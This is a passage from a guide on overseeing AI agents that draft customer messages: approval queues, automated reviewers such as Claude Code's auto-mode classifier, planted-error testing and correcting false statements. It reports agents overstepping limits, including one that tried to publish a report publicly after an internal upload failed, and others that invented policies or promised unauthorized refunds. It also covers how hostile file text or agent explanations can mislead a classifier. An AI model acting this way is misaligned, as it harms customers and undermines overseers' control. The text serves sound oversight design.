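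The assumed jump from 10% to 60% also needs testing. In Yan's experiment, a model cut the prompts from 18 to 10, and the share that were overreach rose from 39% to 70%. People spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8, but they blocked no more of the overreach. Eighteen prompts is hardly overload, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit for someone who faces 600. It does suggest that extra time won't help much if the approver doesn't know what to check.

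A larger shop could hire four approvers to cover the 30 hours it takes to read everything. At a catch rate of 60%, they would stop 7.2 bad drafts a day, 1.8 more than one approver with a well-selected queue. The extra 27 hours would cost $1,080 at $40 an hour, or $600 for each additional bad draft stopped. Reading everything is worth the expense if the average bad email among the unselected drafts costs the shop more than $600.

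The shop can also reduce the queue by not producing drafts that nobody needs. In the New York study of AI-drafted replies to patients, the software wrote a draft for every message, although 80% of the messages never received a reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* notes that this added to the staff's review burden.

### The cost of delay

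If an overloaded approver refuses to rush, drafts pile up instead. At 3 minutes per draft, one person can check 160 drafts in eight hours. If 600 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 440 a day and reaches 2,200 by the end of a five-day week, by which time many of the answers are out of date.

Even when the queue is manageable, the shop has to decide when drafts get reviewed. An approver who handles the 60 drafts in two sittings can concentrate, but a customer who writes just after the second sitting waits until the next day. Checking each draft as it arrives is faster for customers but interrupts the approver up to 60 times a day. The shop could check price offers within the hour and leave less urgent drafts for the next sitting.

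Deadlines can also defeat a checkpoint. One programmer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding "I'm not going to read anything". If a press office sends a statement for approval ten minutes before a deadline, the approver is in much the same position. The organization should set a cutoff for submitting drafts and decide beforehand what happens to those that miss it.

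Sometimes the draft itself causes the delay. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians, which concluded that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. If the shop's approvers rewrite most drafts of a certain kind, the agent should stop writing those drafts and just collect the facts.

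### Making approval slower on purpose

Some delay can be useful if it makes the approver think. Mitchell and colleagues call this "strategic friction". In one version, the approver records their own answer before seeing the agent's. For a refund, Keller would first see only the customer's request and the order record, and enter how much she thinks the shop owes. If she entered $380 and the draft offered $420, the software would highlight the difference.

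This works because Keller can't enter the amount without looking at the order. She could tick a box labeled "I have checked the facts" without checking anything. They also suggest asking what assumption an approval rests on. That question makes sense for a press statement, but someone approving a hundred refunds would probably start giving the same two-word answer each time.

Adding friction to approvals is practical only when the queue is short. If Keller's extra step takes 20 seconds per draft, it adds 20 minutes a day for 60 drafts but 3 hours and 20 minutes for 600. The shop should keep it for statements where a mistake would do serious harm and the approver can work out the right answer independently.

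Approvers may dislike a screen that helps them make better decisions. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that do less to prevent overreliance. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people made better decisions with the screen organized around consequences than with the simplest screen, but their average workload rating was also higher, at 43 out of 100 compared with 27. Approvers' opinions are therefore a poor way to choose between screens. Of the physicians who missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, 80% agreed that the AI drafts reduced their cognitive workload, and 75% considered them safe to use.

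## Using automated reviewers and fixed wording where people cannot read every message

An organization can make approval slower only if the recipient can wait, and a customer in a live chat usually can't. If a proper check takes three minutes and the customer asks six questions, the approvals add 18 minutes to the chat, even if an approver is always free. For its chat, and for the emails nobody has time to read, the furniture shop needs controls that work in seconds. The main options, from most to least restrictive, are:

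| Control | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers for prices, refunds and legal terms | Invented terms and accidental promises | The agent picks the wrong answer, or the answer is out of date | Staff must write and update the answers, and unusual questions get a poor reply |
| Answers drawn only from approved pages, with a citation | Policies that exist nowhere | The answer misstates the page it cites | Staff must keep the pages complete and consistent |
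| Limits on amounts | Large unauthorized payments | The agent promises more than it can pay | Customers with larger claims wait |
| An automated reviewer | Some errors that no fixed rule describes | Plausible falsehoods get through | A short delay, a fee per message and some good replies blocked |
| Handover to a person | An agent that keeps talking when it can't help | Nobody is free, or the person is wrong too | Staff time |

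The shop can combine these, for example by using fixed answers for refunds and letting the agent write freely about fabric care.

### Fixed answers, approved pages and limits

With fixed answers, the agent picks from a list and software fills in the amount or date from the order record. A manager approves each sentence once, and the shop can then send it thousands of times. The agent can't misstate a 30-day return period as 90 days, but it can still quote that period to someone whose made-to-order sofa isn't returnable. If the right answer can be determined from a record, software should choose it instead of the agent.

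Fixed wording also suits notices that the law requires. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a US bank customer who reports an unauthorized payment orally. If the bank requires written confirmation, it must say so at that point and tell the customer where to send it. An agent can file the dispute correctly but omit the notice, whereas software can attach it every time.

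For other questions, the agent can answer from approved pages. The software should show the customer the passage behind each answer and hold any answer that has none. A link alone is not enough, since Air Canada's chatbot linked to a page that contradicted its answer. Software can easily confirm that a quotation appears on a page, but it has more trouble telling whether a paraphrase means the same thing.

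A refund limit caps what the agent can pay but doesn't stop it from promising more. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a test in which an airline agent offered a customer a cancellation and a $100 travel certificate, neither of which the airline's policy allowed. The agent also invented a flight and a rule about insurance. The conversation was still scored as a success because it ended before the agent changed anything in the database. A real customer would have left expecting the certificate, so the shop should also hold any chat reply with an amount that doesn't match the order record or price list.

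### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

Fixed rules can't anticipate every error, so an organization may also want a model that judges each action. One example is auto mode, Claude Code's automated review. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, while agents built with Anthropic's developer kit still started with manual approval.

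Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. Actions that only read information, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without review.
2. Most other actions go to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks them. Its first pass is a quick yes or no that leans toward blocking.
3. If the first pass flags an action, the classifier looks again and reasons through the case before deciding.
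4. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, not a way around the block.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually. If no user is present, the run ends.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because these could lead it to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, since these may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included the explanations, files and web pages, the classifier did worse on a set of real dangerous actions. When Anthropic gave it only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that the user had plainly requested. Under the chosen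 design, however, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a record or made it up.

A vague request doesn't count as permission. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize it to overwrite a project's shared history, but specifically asking it to overwrite that history does. Some actions stay blocked even if the user asks for them. For example, the built-in rules block sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

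The rules on destinations are the most relevant to publishing. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because an upload that is routine in one place can be a leak in another. Public sites for sharing text and code count as untrusted until someone at the organization lists them as trusted.

In a case Anthropic describes from its own offices, an agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. The agent was only looking for another way to finish its task, but it would have published the report without approval.

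An organization can keep auto mode on and still require a person's approval for particular commands. Anthropic's guide warns that a simple rule matches only the beginning of a command, so the agent could still upload something without approval by writing the command differently. A check that examines the full command is more reliable.

### How often auto mode is wrong

The automated reviewer that stopped 89% of planted commands, when human testers stopped 13.6%, did less well on some other tests.

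| What Anthropic measured | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions missed | 17% | March 2026, 52 real cases in which the agent did more than the user had authorized |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% | March 2026, 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic's employees were using |
| Synthetic attacks missed | 12%, then 7% | Before and after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, using attacks by the safety company Apollo Research |

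The 17% miss rate represents about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of these actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The second pass removed nearly all the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through.

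The fall from 12% to 7% partly reflects attacks that Apollo had already shown to Anthropic. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the stronger classifier caught about half of the attacks previously missed and missed about 2% of those previously caught. Because the tests used deliberately malicious attacks, 7% is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. The earlier comparison of flagged sessions found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% under auto mode and 6.3% under manual approval. Those figures don't give a miss rate either, because they cover only sessions that already looked suspicious. The sessions date from May and June 2026, and a model graded the harm in them.

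In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through hostile text succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of how well the reviewer works, because only 0.09% of the attempts succeeded on average even without auto mode.

Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in auto mode, reports that business users who adopted it complete about 25% more code changes. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

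### From commands to statements

A programmer's messages show the classifier what the programmer has authorized. In a customer chat, the person typing is the customer, who benefits from any refund, so the reviewer has to compare the reply with the shop's policy instead. It also has to read the agent's reply, which exposes it to the persuasion that Anthropic tried to avoid. A draft that mentions "the exception your manager approved" could mislead the reviewer as well as the customer. The shop can reduce this risk by having software fetch the policy and order record directly and by withholding the agent's reasoning from the reviewer.

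*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a reviewer for AI agents in customer service. Before the agent changes a booking or an order, the reviewer reads the whole conversation and the written policy. It then allows the change or tells the agent which condition is missing. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, argue that checking single actions doesn't guide an agent through a procedure with several steps, such as identifying the customer and asking for confirmation. Their reviewer tracks the whole procedure throughout the conversation.

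Measurements of how often customer-service agents break policy vary widely. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), agents avoided every forbidden action in 91.2% of 2,640 trials. Yu and colleagues gave seven models 120 simulated tasks in fields such as banking and insurance. In 55.5% of the runs, the model reached the right result but broke at least one process requirement. Only 13.8% of runs got both the result and the process right. The studies differed in both their tasks and their definitions of failure. The 91.2% figure covers only forbidden actions, while Yu and colleagues also counted failures to do or say something required, such as giving a notice.

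Of the 466 runs that reached the right result through a faulty process, fixed rules flagged 137 and an AI judge flagged 428, with some overlap. To check the judge, a software expert reviewed 120 conversations. The published percentages imply that the expert found faults in 93, and that the judge caught 83 of these but also flagged 4 of the 27 conversations without faults. The researchers had used the same conversations to refine the judge, so it might do worse on new ones.

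A catch rate of 83 in 93 is high, but the false alarms would be expensive in a chat where most replies are fine. Suppose 20 of the shop's 1,000 replies are bad. This table applies the error rates from both tests:

| Reviewer with the error rates of | Bad replies stopped | Good replies stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The AI judge in *CXBench* | 18 | 145 |
| Auto mode in March 2026 | 17 | 4 |

If every blocked reply sends the customer to an employee, the first reviewer causes 145 unnecessary handovers. The comparison is rough, because 27 sound conversations are too few for a precise rate and the judge graded whole conversations. But a shop that asks a supplier only about the catch rate could end up with a reviewer that overwhelms its staff.

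In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted violations in 318 simulated conversations with airline, health care and insurance agents. The best general-purpose model flagged 91–95% of the violations, depending on the industry, and GPT-5 flagged 78–84%. The researchers favored violations that an AI judge had overlooked, so ordinary ones may be easier to catch. A small model they trained for the task caught more than GPT-5 in all three industries, so an organization may not need the largest model.

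GPT-5 was often too strict with good replies and too lenient with bad ones. It sometimes required exact wording where the guidelines allowed a paraphrase. In some airline conversations, it accepted an agent that kept talking when the agent should have transferred the customer to a person.

These results concern written procedures, where a reviewer can compare a reply with a rule, for instance by checking the amount, date and item of a refund. To judge whether a statement is true, the reviewer needs the right facts. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, studied actions that look acceptable because the agent can't see the fact that makes them violations. For example, an email with a customer's file may look routine even though the recipient no longer works for that customer. Their reviewer, which could consult the business data, did substantially better than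 a filter that read only the content.

Legal risk and tone are harder to test. A reply of "sounds reasonable" can commit the shop, depending on what the customer has just proposed. A model can recognize an insult, but it can't learn from a policy document whether a particular apology will calm a customer or make things worse. The shop should continue to have a person review unusual offers, admissions and press statements.

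### When the agent and its reviewer make the same mistake

Suppose a shop's automated reviewer misses 20% of bad replies, and the shop adds a second that also misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of bad replies get past both, but if they miss the same replies, 20% still do.

Different models' mistakes are correlated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more when the models are individually accurate, or when they share a developer or a basic design. This suggests choosing a reviewer from a different company than the agent's, although in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), AI judges from different companies were about as correlated as those from the same company.

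A different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster models made for grading. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such grading model, even when set to reason at length. Some of this overlap may come from the human ratings used as the correct answers, because the raters sometimes disagreed or followed unwritten conventions.

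Yu and colleagues replaced their judge with a newer model from the same company, and the final verdicts matched in 92% of cases. Their results therefore don't depend much on which of the two models they used. The agreement is weak evidence that the verdicts are right, because related models can make the same mistakes, and part of the agreement came from the fixed rules that both versions used.

The shop will probably gain more from giving the reviewer different information than from giving it a different model. If the agent and the reviewer both read last year's returns policy, both will accept last year's answer. Checking a price against the current price list catches an error even if a model would accept it.

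### Handing the conversation to a person

When a control blocks a reply, the customer still needs an answer. The shop can borrow auto mode's rule and transfer the chat to an employee after a set number of blocked replies, perhaps two, since customers are less patient than programmers. Software should make the transfer, because an agent can write "I'm connecting you now" without connecting anyone. The employee needs the conversation so far and a list of any promises the agent has made.

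California's AB 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026, will require some companies to offer customers a way to reach a person starting on 1 January 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), it applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue that serve customers in California. During regular business hours, these businesses must give customers a simple way to ask for a human, then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. They also may not present their chatbots as human.

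The right is limited. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it. Penalties are at most $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. "Commercially reasonable" standards designed to achieve compliance count as good faith. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, and hospitals are exempt for most of their communications. An earlier version, which CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) preserves, also required a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach anyone.

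Companies resisted the time limit because prompt handovers require available staff. Government Technology reports that the bill originally allowed five minutes and that lobbyists at one point asked for an hour. If 50 of the furniture shop's customers ask for a person each day and each conversation takes 10 minutes, the shop needs a little more than eight hours of work, about one full-time job. But if 30 of them ask in the same hour after a delivery truck breaks down, the shop needs five people to serve them all within that hour. The law's appointment option helps with such peaks.

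How suppliers charge can also affect handovers to employees. A business that pays for the AI conversation and then for an employee's time has a reason to make the employee hard to reach. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the handover into their AI service products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes.

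AB 1609 doesn't require anyone to check what the chatbot tells customers. Customers can ask for a person if they get no useful answer, but they have no reason to ask if they get a wrong answer that sounds confident.

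## Testing whether the checkpoint works and correcting what got through

Customers who believe a wrong answer don't complain about it, so an organization has to look for its checkpoint's failures. The approval log doesn't help much, because it records only that someone clicked "approve".

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), doesn't count clicking "approve" as meaningful human involvement on its own. For example, if a hiring manager approves the rejection of applicants with low automated scores without properly reviewing them, the ICO treats the rejections as solely automated decisions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect errors, how well they intervene, how long they take and how the organization recovers, not just whether an approval step exists.

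### What to measure

No single number can show that approvers are reading carefully, because each has an innocent explanation.

| Measure | What may indicate poor review | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted errors | It falls and stays down | The latest planted errors were harder |
| Rejections and edits, by tier | They fall although the agent makes as many errors as before | Approvers have stopped correcting matters of taste |
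| Time per decision against length of text | Long drafts take no longer than short ones | The long drafts follow a familiar template |
| Change over a shift | Later decisions are faster and miss more | Different kinds of drafts arrive later in the day |
| Requests for more information | The approver stops opening records, even for large refunds | The screen already shows the facts |
| Errors found after release | Their number rises | Somebody has started looking harder |

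IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, because a low rate may mean they are rubber-stamping. The rate is easier to interpret when the agent's own error rate is known. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on oversight of AI in software security, a person who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. Suppose careful checks have shown that 2% of the furniture shop's drafts are wrong, and that errors occur independently. An approver who accepts 50 in a row may have done nothing wrong, since there is a 36% chance that all 50 are sound. The chance that 500 in a row are sound is about 1 in 24,000, so an approver who accepts that many has almost certainly missed an error.

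The shop should calculate these rates separately for each tier and kind of statement, because in a combined rate, hundreds of standard notices would hide what happens to price offers. Nobody approves first-tier messages, so the equivalent figure for them is the share of sampled messages that a reviewer would have changed. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. If three approvers reject 8% of similar drafts and a fourth rejects 1%, the shop should find out why.

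Mitchell and colleagues list behavioral signs that a reviewer may have stopped reviewing:

- Review time drops while the approval rate stays the same, or doesn't rise when the work gets more complex.
- The reviewer disagrees with the agent less often as fatigue or complexity increases.
- The reviewer doesn't ask for more information when the stakes rise.

The last sign is their own proposal, and they have not tested it, but there is some evidence for using time. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on those tasks and 5.8 minutes on the ones where they missed it. Some of the difference must be repair time, so the figures overstate how much longer the successful participants spent checking.

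Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Activity was also a poor guide. Participants who fixed the defect spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading, so a manager who counts clicks and keystrokes could mistake careful approvers for lazy ones.

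Very short review times are easier to interpret than long ones. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word email takes 75 seconds to read, so someone who approves it in 10 seconds hasn't read it all. But if an email stays open for five minutes, the reviewer may have been away for part of that time.

A reviewer's performance can also change within a shift. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research center, cites a study in which airport baggage screeners detected fewer threats after only ten minutes when their workload was high. To check for such a decline, the shop has to spread its planted errors randomly over the day.

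Rechecking approved drafts gives an estimate of how many real errors get through. Suppose the shop's approvers reject or correct 90 bad drafts in a month and approve 1,110 others unchanged. A colleague checks a random 200 of those against the order records and finds 6 errors, which suggests about 33 among the 1,110. That would mean the approvers caught about 90 of 123 bad drafts, or 73%. With only six errors found, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 85%, and it is lower still if the colleague missed errors too. The CMA also tells businesses to review complaints, which can reveal errors the sample missed but can't show how common they are.

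### What airports learned from planted threats

A planted error is a known bad item that the organization puts into the review queue and keeps from going out. Airports have used a similar method for baggage screening for at least two decades, because real bombs are too rare to show how well a screener would spot one. The X-ray machine projects a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they see a threat, and the machine immediately shows whether it was a projection. It also alerts them when they miss a projection, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

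*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who caught more projected threats also tended to do better in the covert tests, but they caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected ones. A catch rate on planted errors is therefore better for comparing one period with another than for predicting how many real errors will get through.

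Some projected threats may be too easy to recognize. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images with projected threats. They judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 8% for threats projected onto bags and 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray.

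### Planting errors in an email queue

The shop can make realistic test drafts by taking sound drafts and changing one thing, preferably to an error the agent has made before. A test draft might use last year's return period, offer a refund for the wrong item or promise a delivery date that no record supports. The rest of the draft has to match the order the approver opens, because a planted draft with a nonexistent order number is easy to spot.

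Some of the planted errors should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that no reviewer caught were all deletions of information. The shop can test its own automated reviewer the same way, but it should also include sound drafts to measure false alarms, which Litvak did not do. Combining several reviewers' findings also combines their false alarms.

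The mix of easy and difficult planted errors should stay about the same from month to month. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed the defect 75% of the time in one task and only 8% of the time in another. An organization that planted mostly easy errors in May and mostly hard ones in June would see a sharp drop in the share caught, even if its approvers hadn't changed.

A planted error must never reach a customer. The safest design keeps planted drafts where the release service cannot fetch them, so that clicking "approve" only records a decision. The shop should test this block with harmless text first, because exercises can go wrong. In January 2018, an exercise led Hawaii's emergency agency to send the whole state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, according to the *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* by the FCC, the US communications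 regulator.

After the approver reviews each planted draft, the screen should show what was wrong with it. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the increase. The effect of seeing an error may fade quickly. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a sound task came in between. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to plant a few errors every day rather than hold one large test a year.

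If the shop adds 3 drafts with planted errors to its daily queue of 60, they make up about 5% of what the approver sees, slightly above the 1% to 4% of bags in which airports plant test threats. This gives the shop 60 results in 20 working days and takes the approver 9 extra minutes a day if each draft takes 3 minutes. Planting also makes errors more common, which may make approvers more alert. Airports want this effect, but it means the catch rate may fall once the planting stops.

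### Telling a real decline from chance

Suppose the approvers catch 42 of the 60 planted errors, or 70%. The 95% interval runs from about 57% to 80%, so the result is reasonably compatible with any true catch rate in that range. The next month they catch 36 of 60, or 60%. This drop could be due to chance. If the true rate were 65% in both months, there would be a more than 25% chance of the two results differing by at least 10 points.

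With 60 planted errors a month, the shop has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to about 45%. To have the same chance of detecting a fall to 60%, it would need about 360 a month, far too many for a queue of this size. Combining three months of results is more practical. If the approvers catch 126 of 180, the rate is still 70%, but the interval narrows to between 63% and 76%. However, a real decline takes longer to show up.

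Results for individual approvers are even less certain. If four approvers share the 60 planted errors equally, each sees 15, and someone who catches 10 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 42% to 85%. Because that range is so wide, a ranking of the four by monthly score would mostly reflect luck.

Buser and colleagues calculated how many projected threats an airport needs to distinguish between screeners' performance reliably. They defined reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression, but they recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the screener. Reaching 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 took an average of 125, 214 and 481 projections per screener. An approver who sees 60 planted errors a month would need about two, three and a half and eight months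 to reach the same levels. These times are rough estimates, because the shop's approvers may differ from each other more or less than the screeners did.

Approvers should know that the shop plants errors, though not when. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. At many European airports, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to the X-ray machine. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. Monitoring can also distort the work, because approvers will leave drafts open while they do something else if the shop punishes quick approvals, and will reject sound drafts if it rewards rejections.

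### When to tighten, loosen or remove a gate

Two numbers matter most for this decision: how often the agent is wrong and how many errors the approvers catch.

| | The agent makes few errors | The agent makes many errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Approvers catch most planted errors** | Loosen the gate and check a sample after release, if a correction would repair the harm | Keep the gate and fix the agent |
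| **Approvers miss most planted errors** | Replace the gate with sampling or fixed limits, unless a single error could be disastrous | Stop sending this kind of statement until the agent or the gate improves |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that when volume is high, approving every action catches fewer errors than auditing a sample of actions that stay within firm limits. This is plausible for delivery updates but less so for press statements, and the paper doesn't test it on people who approve messages.

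A low catch rate alone is a poor reason to remove a gate. In the earlier example, each price offer has a 2% chance of a $5,000 error, so a $2 review that catches only 20% of errors prevents an average of $20 in losses per offer. The shop should keep that gate and find out why it misses so many errors.

The shop can tighten the checkpoint without adding approvals, for example by sending each approver fewer drafts or showing the missing record on the screen. It can also require a second approver for anything that goes to thousands of people. It should decide in advance which results will trigger a change, because a manager who has already seen a bad number can easily find an excuse for it. The ICO's *Human review* guidance recommends setting target accuracy rates and tolerances, and suggests going back to manual review when automated decisions fall short of them.

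### Correcting a wrong statement

Hawaii's missile alert is a good example of how a slow correction makes a mistake worse. The alert went to phones and television stations at 8:07 a.m. and ended with "This is not a drill." MPR News (2018) gives the times of what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:09 | The agency tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Twitter and Facebook |
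| 8:24 | The governor shares it, after a delay he attributed to not knowing his Twitter password |
| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction through the alert system itself |

The agency knew about the mistake within two minutes, but people who had received the alert only on their phones waited 38 minutes for a correction by phone. According to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, the exercise checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert, and requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert because only the employee who sent it believed the attack was real. Hawaii has since required two people to sign off on both tests and live alerts, according to an FCC statement.

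A business has more time than an emergency agency, but it also needs a procedure before the first mistake. For the furniture shop, it could look like this:

1. **Stop the channel.** A named person switches off the release service for that kind of statement, or for everything if the cause is unclear. Drafts already in the queue wait. The shop should practice this and time it.
2. **Keep the record.** Before anyone changes the prompt or deletes a post, somebody saves the message, the approval, the agent's log and the version of the policy it used.
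3. **Find everyone who received it.** The agent may have made the same false claim in different words, so a search for the exact sentence is not enough. For a public post, the shop also looks for copies and replies.
4. **Correct it as prominently as it was made.** An email gets an email, and a post gets a post on the same account, not a quiet change to the help page. The correction names the error, gives the right information and tells people what to do if they have already acted on the wrong information. A person approves it.
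5. **Decide whether to honor any promise.**
6. **Change the rule that let it through.**

The first four steps can't wait for a full explanation. The CMA expects businesses to act quickly when an agent may be breaking consumer law, especially if it reaches many people or vulnerable customers. Cursor's co-founder apologized on Reddit, where customers were already discussing the invented login policy, but the apology wouldn't have reached a customer who had only seen the email.

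### Honoring a promise or withdrawing it

| | Honor the promise | Withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Easy to estimate for known recipients, but possibly very large for a public offer | Staff time, disputes and compensation for people who relied on it |
| Legal position | Usually settles the matter, especially if the shop confirms in writing that this is an exception | Strong if nobody has accepted or the error was obvious, weak after a customer has accepted a plausible offer |
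| Trust | Customers get what the shop told them they would get | Customers bear the cost of the shop's mistake and may tell others |

The shop can treat customers who have already ordered differently from those who haven't. Suppose its agent emails 200 customers an offer of free delivery, which normally costs $60. By the time the shop notices, 30 of them have ordered and received a confirmation. Honoring the offer for those 30 costs $1,800, and refusing would mean arguing over 30 contracts that the shop has probably already made. Honoring it for all 200 could cost $12,000. The shop can honor the offer for the 30 and promptly withdraw it from the other 170, apologizing and giving anyone who has already acted on it a way to object.

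The organization should apply the same rule to everyone in the same position. If it honors the agent's promises only for customers who complain publicly, others will learn to do the same. But if it honors every promise, people may try to talk the agent into absurd ones, so it can reasonably refuse when the customer must have known the offer was a mistake.

The effect of keeping a chatbot's promise on trust is hard to measure, because companies that do so quietly don't make the news. Delay seems to reduce the benefit. BMW Toronto reinstated its chatbot's offer only after a call from CBC and, according to Canadian Auto Dealer, still got a headline about a "rogue chatbot". Air Canada's refusal to honor what its chatbot had promised, in a dispute over less than C$900, led to the best-known ruling on chatbots.

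### Changing the rule that let it through

The right change depends on how the statement got out. If the shop's rule didn't require approval for it, the shop can move that kind of statement to a stricter tier or have the agent use fixed wording for it. If the message needed approval but went out without it, the gate is broken, and the agent should send nothing until the gate has passed its launch tests again.

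If someone approved the message, the shop should check what that person saw before blaming them. The screen may have left out the price list, or the draft may have been the 200th they reviewed that day. The shop should also recheck other drafts the same person approved around that time, since the cause may have affected those too.

After an agent sends an embarrassing message, the company can use a copy of it as a planted error to test the revised approval process. It can run this test before reopening the channel, with release still blocked so the copy can't go out, and see whether the process catches it. This response is narrower than requiring approval for everything, which the company will be tempted to do but which would demand more of its approvers' attention.
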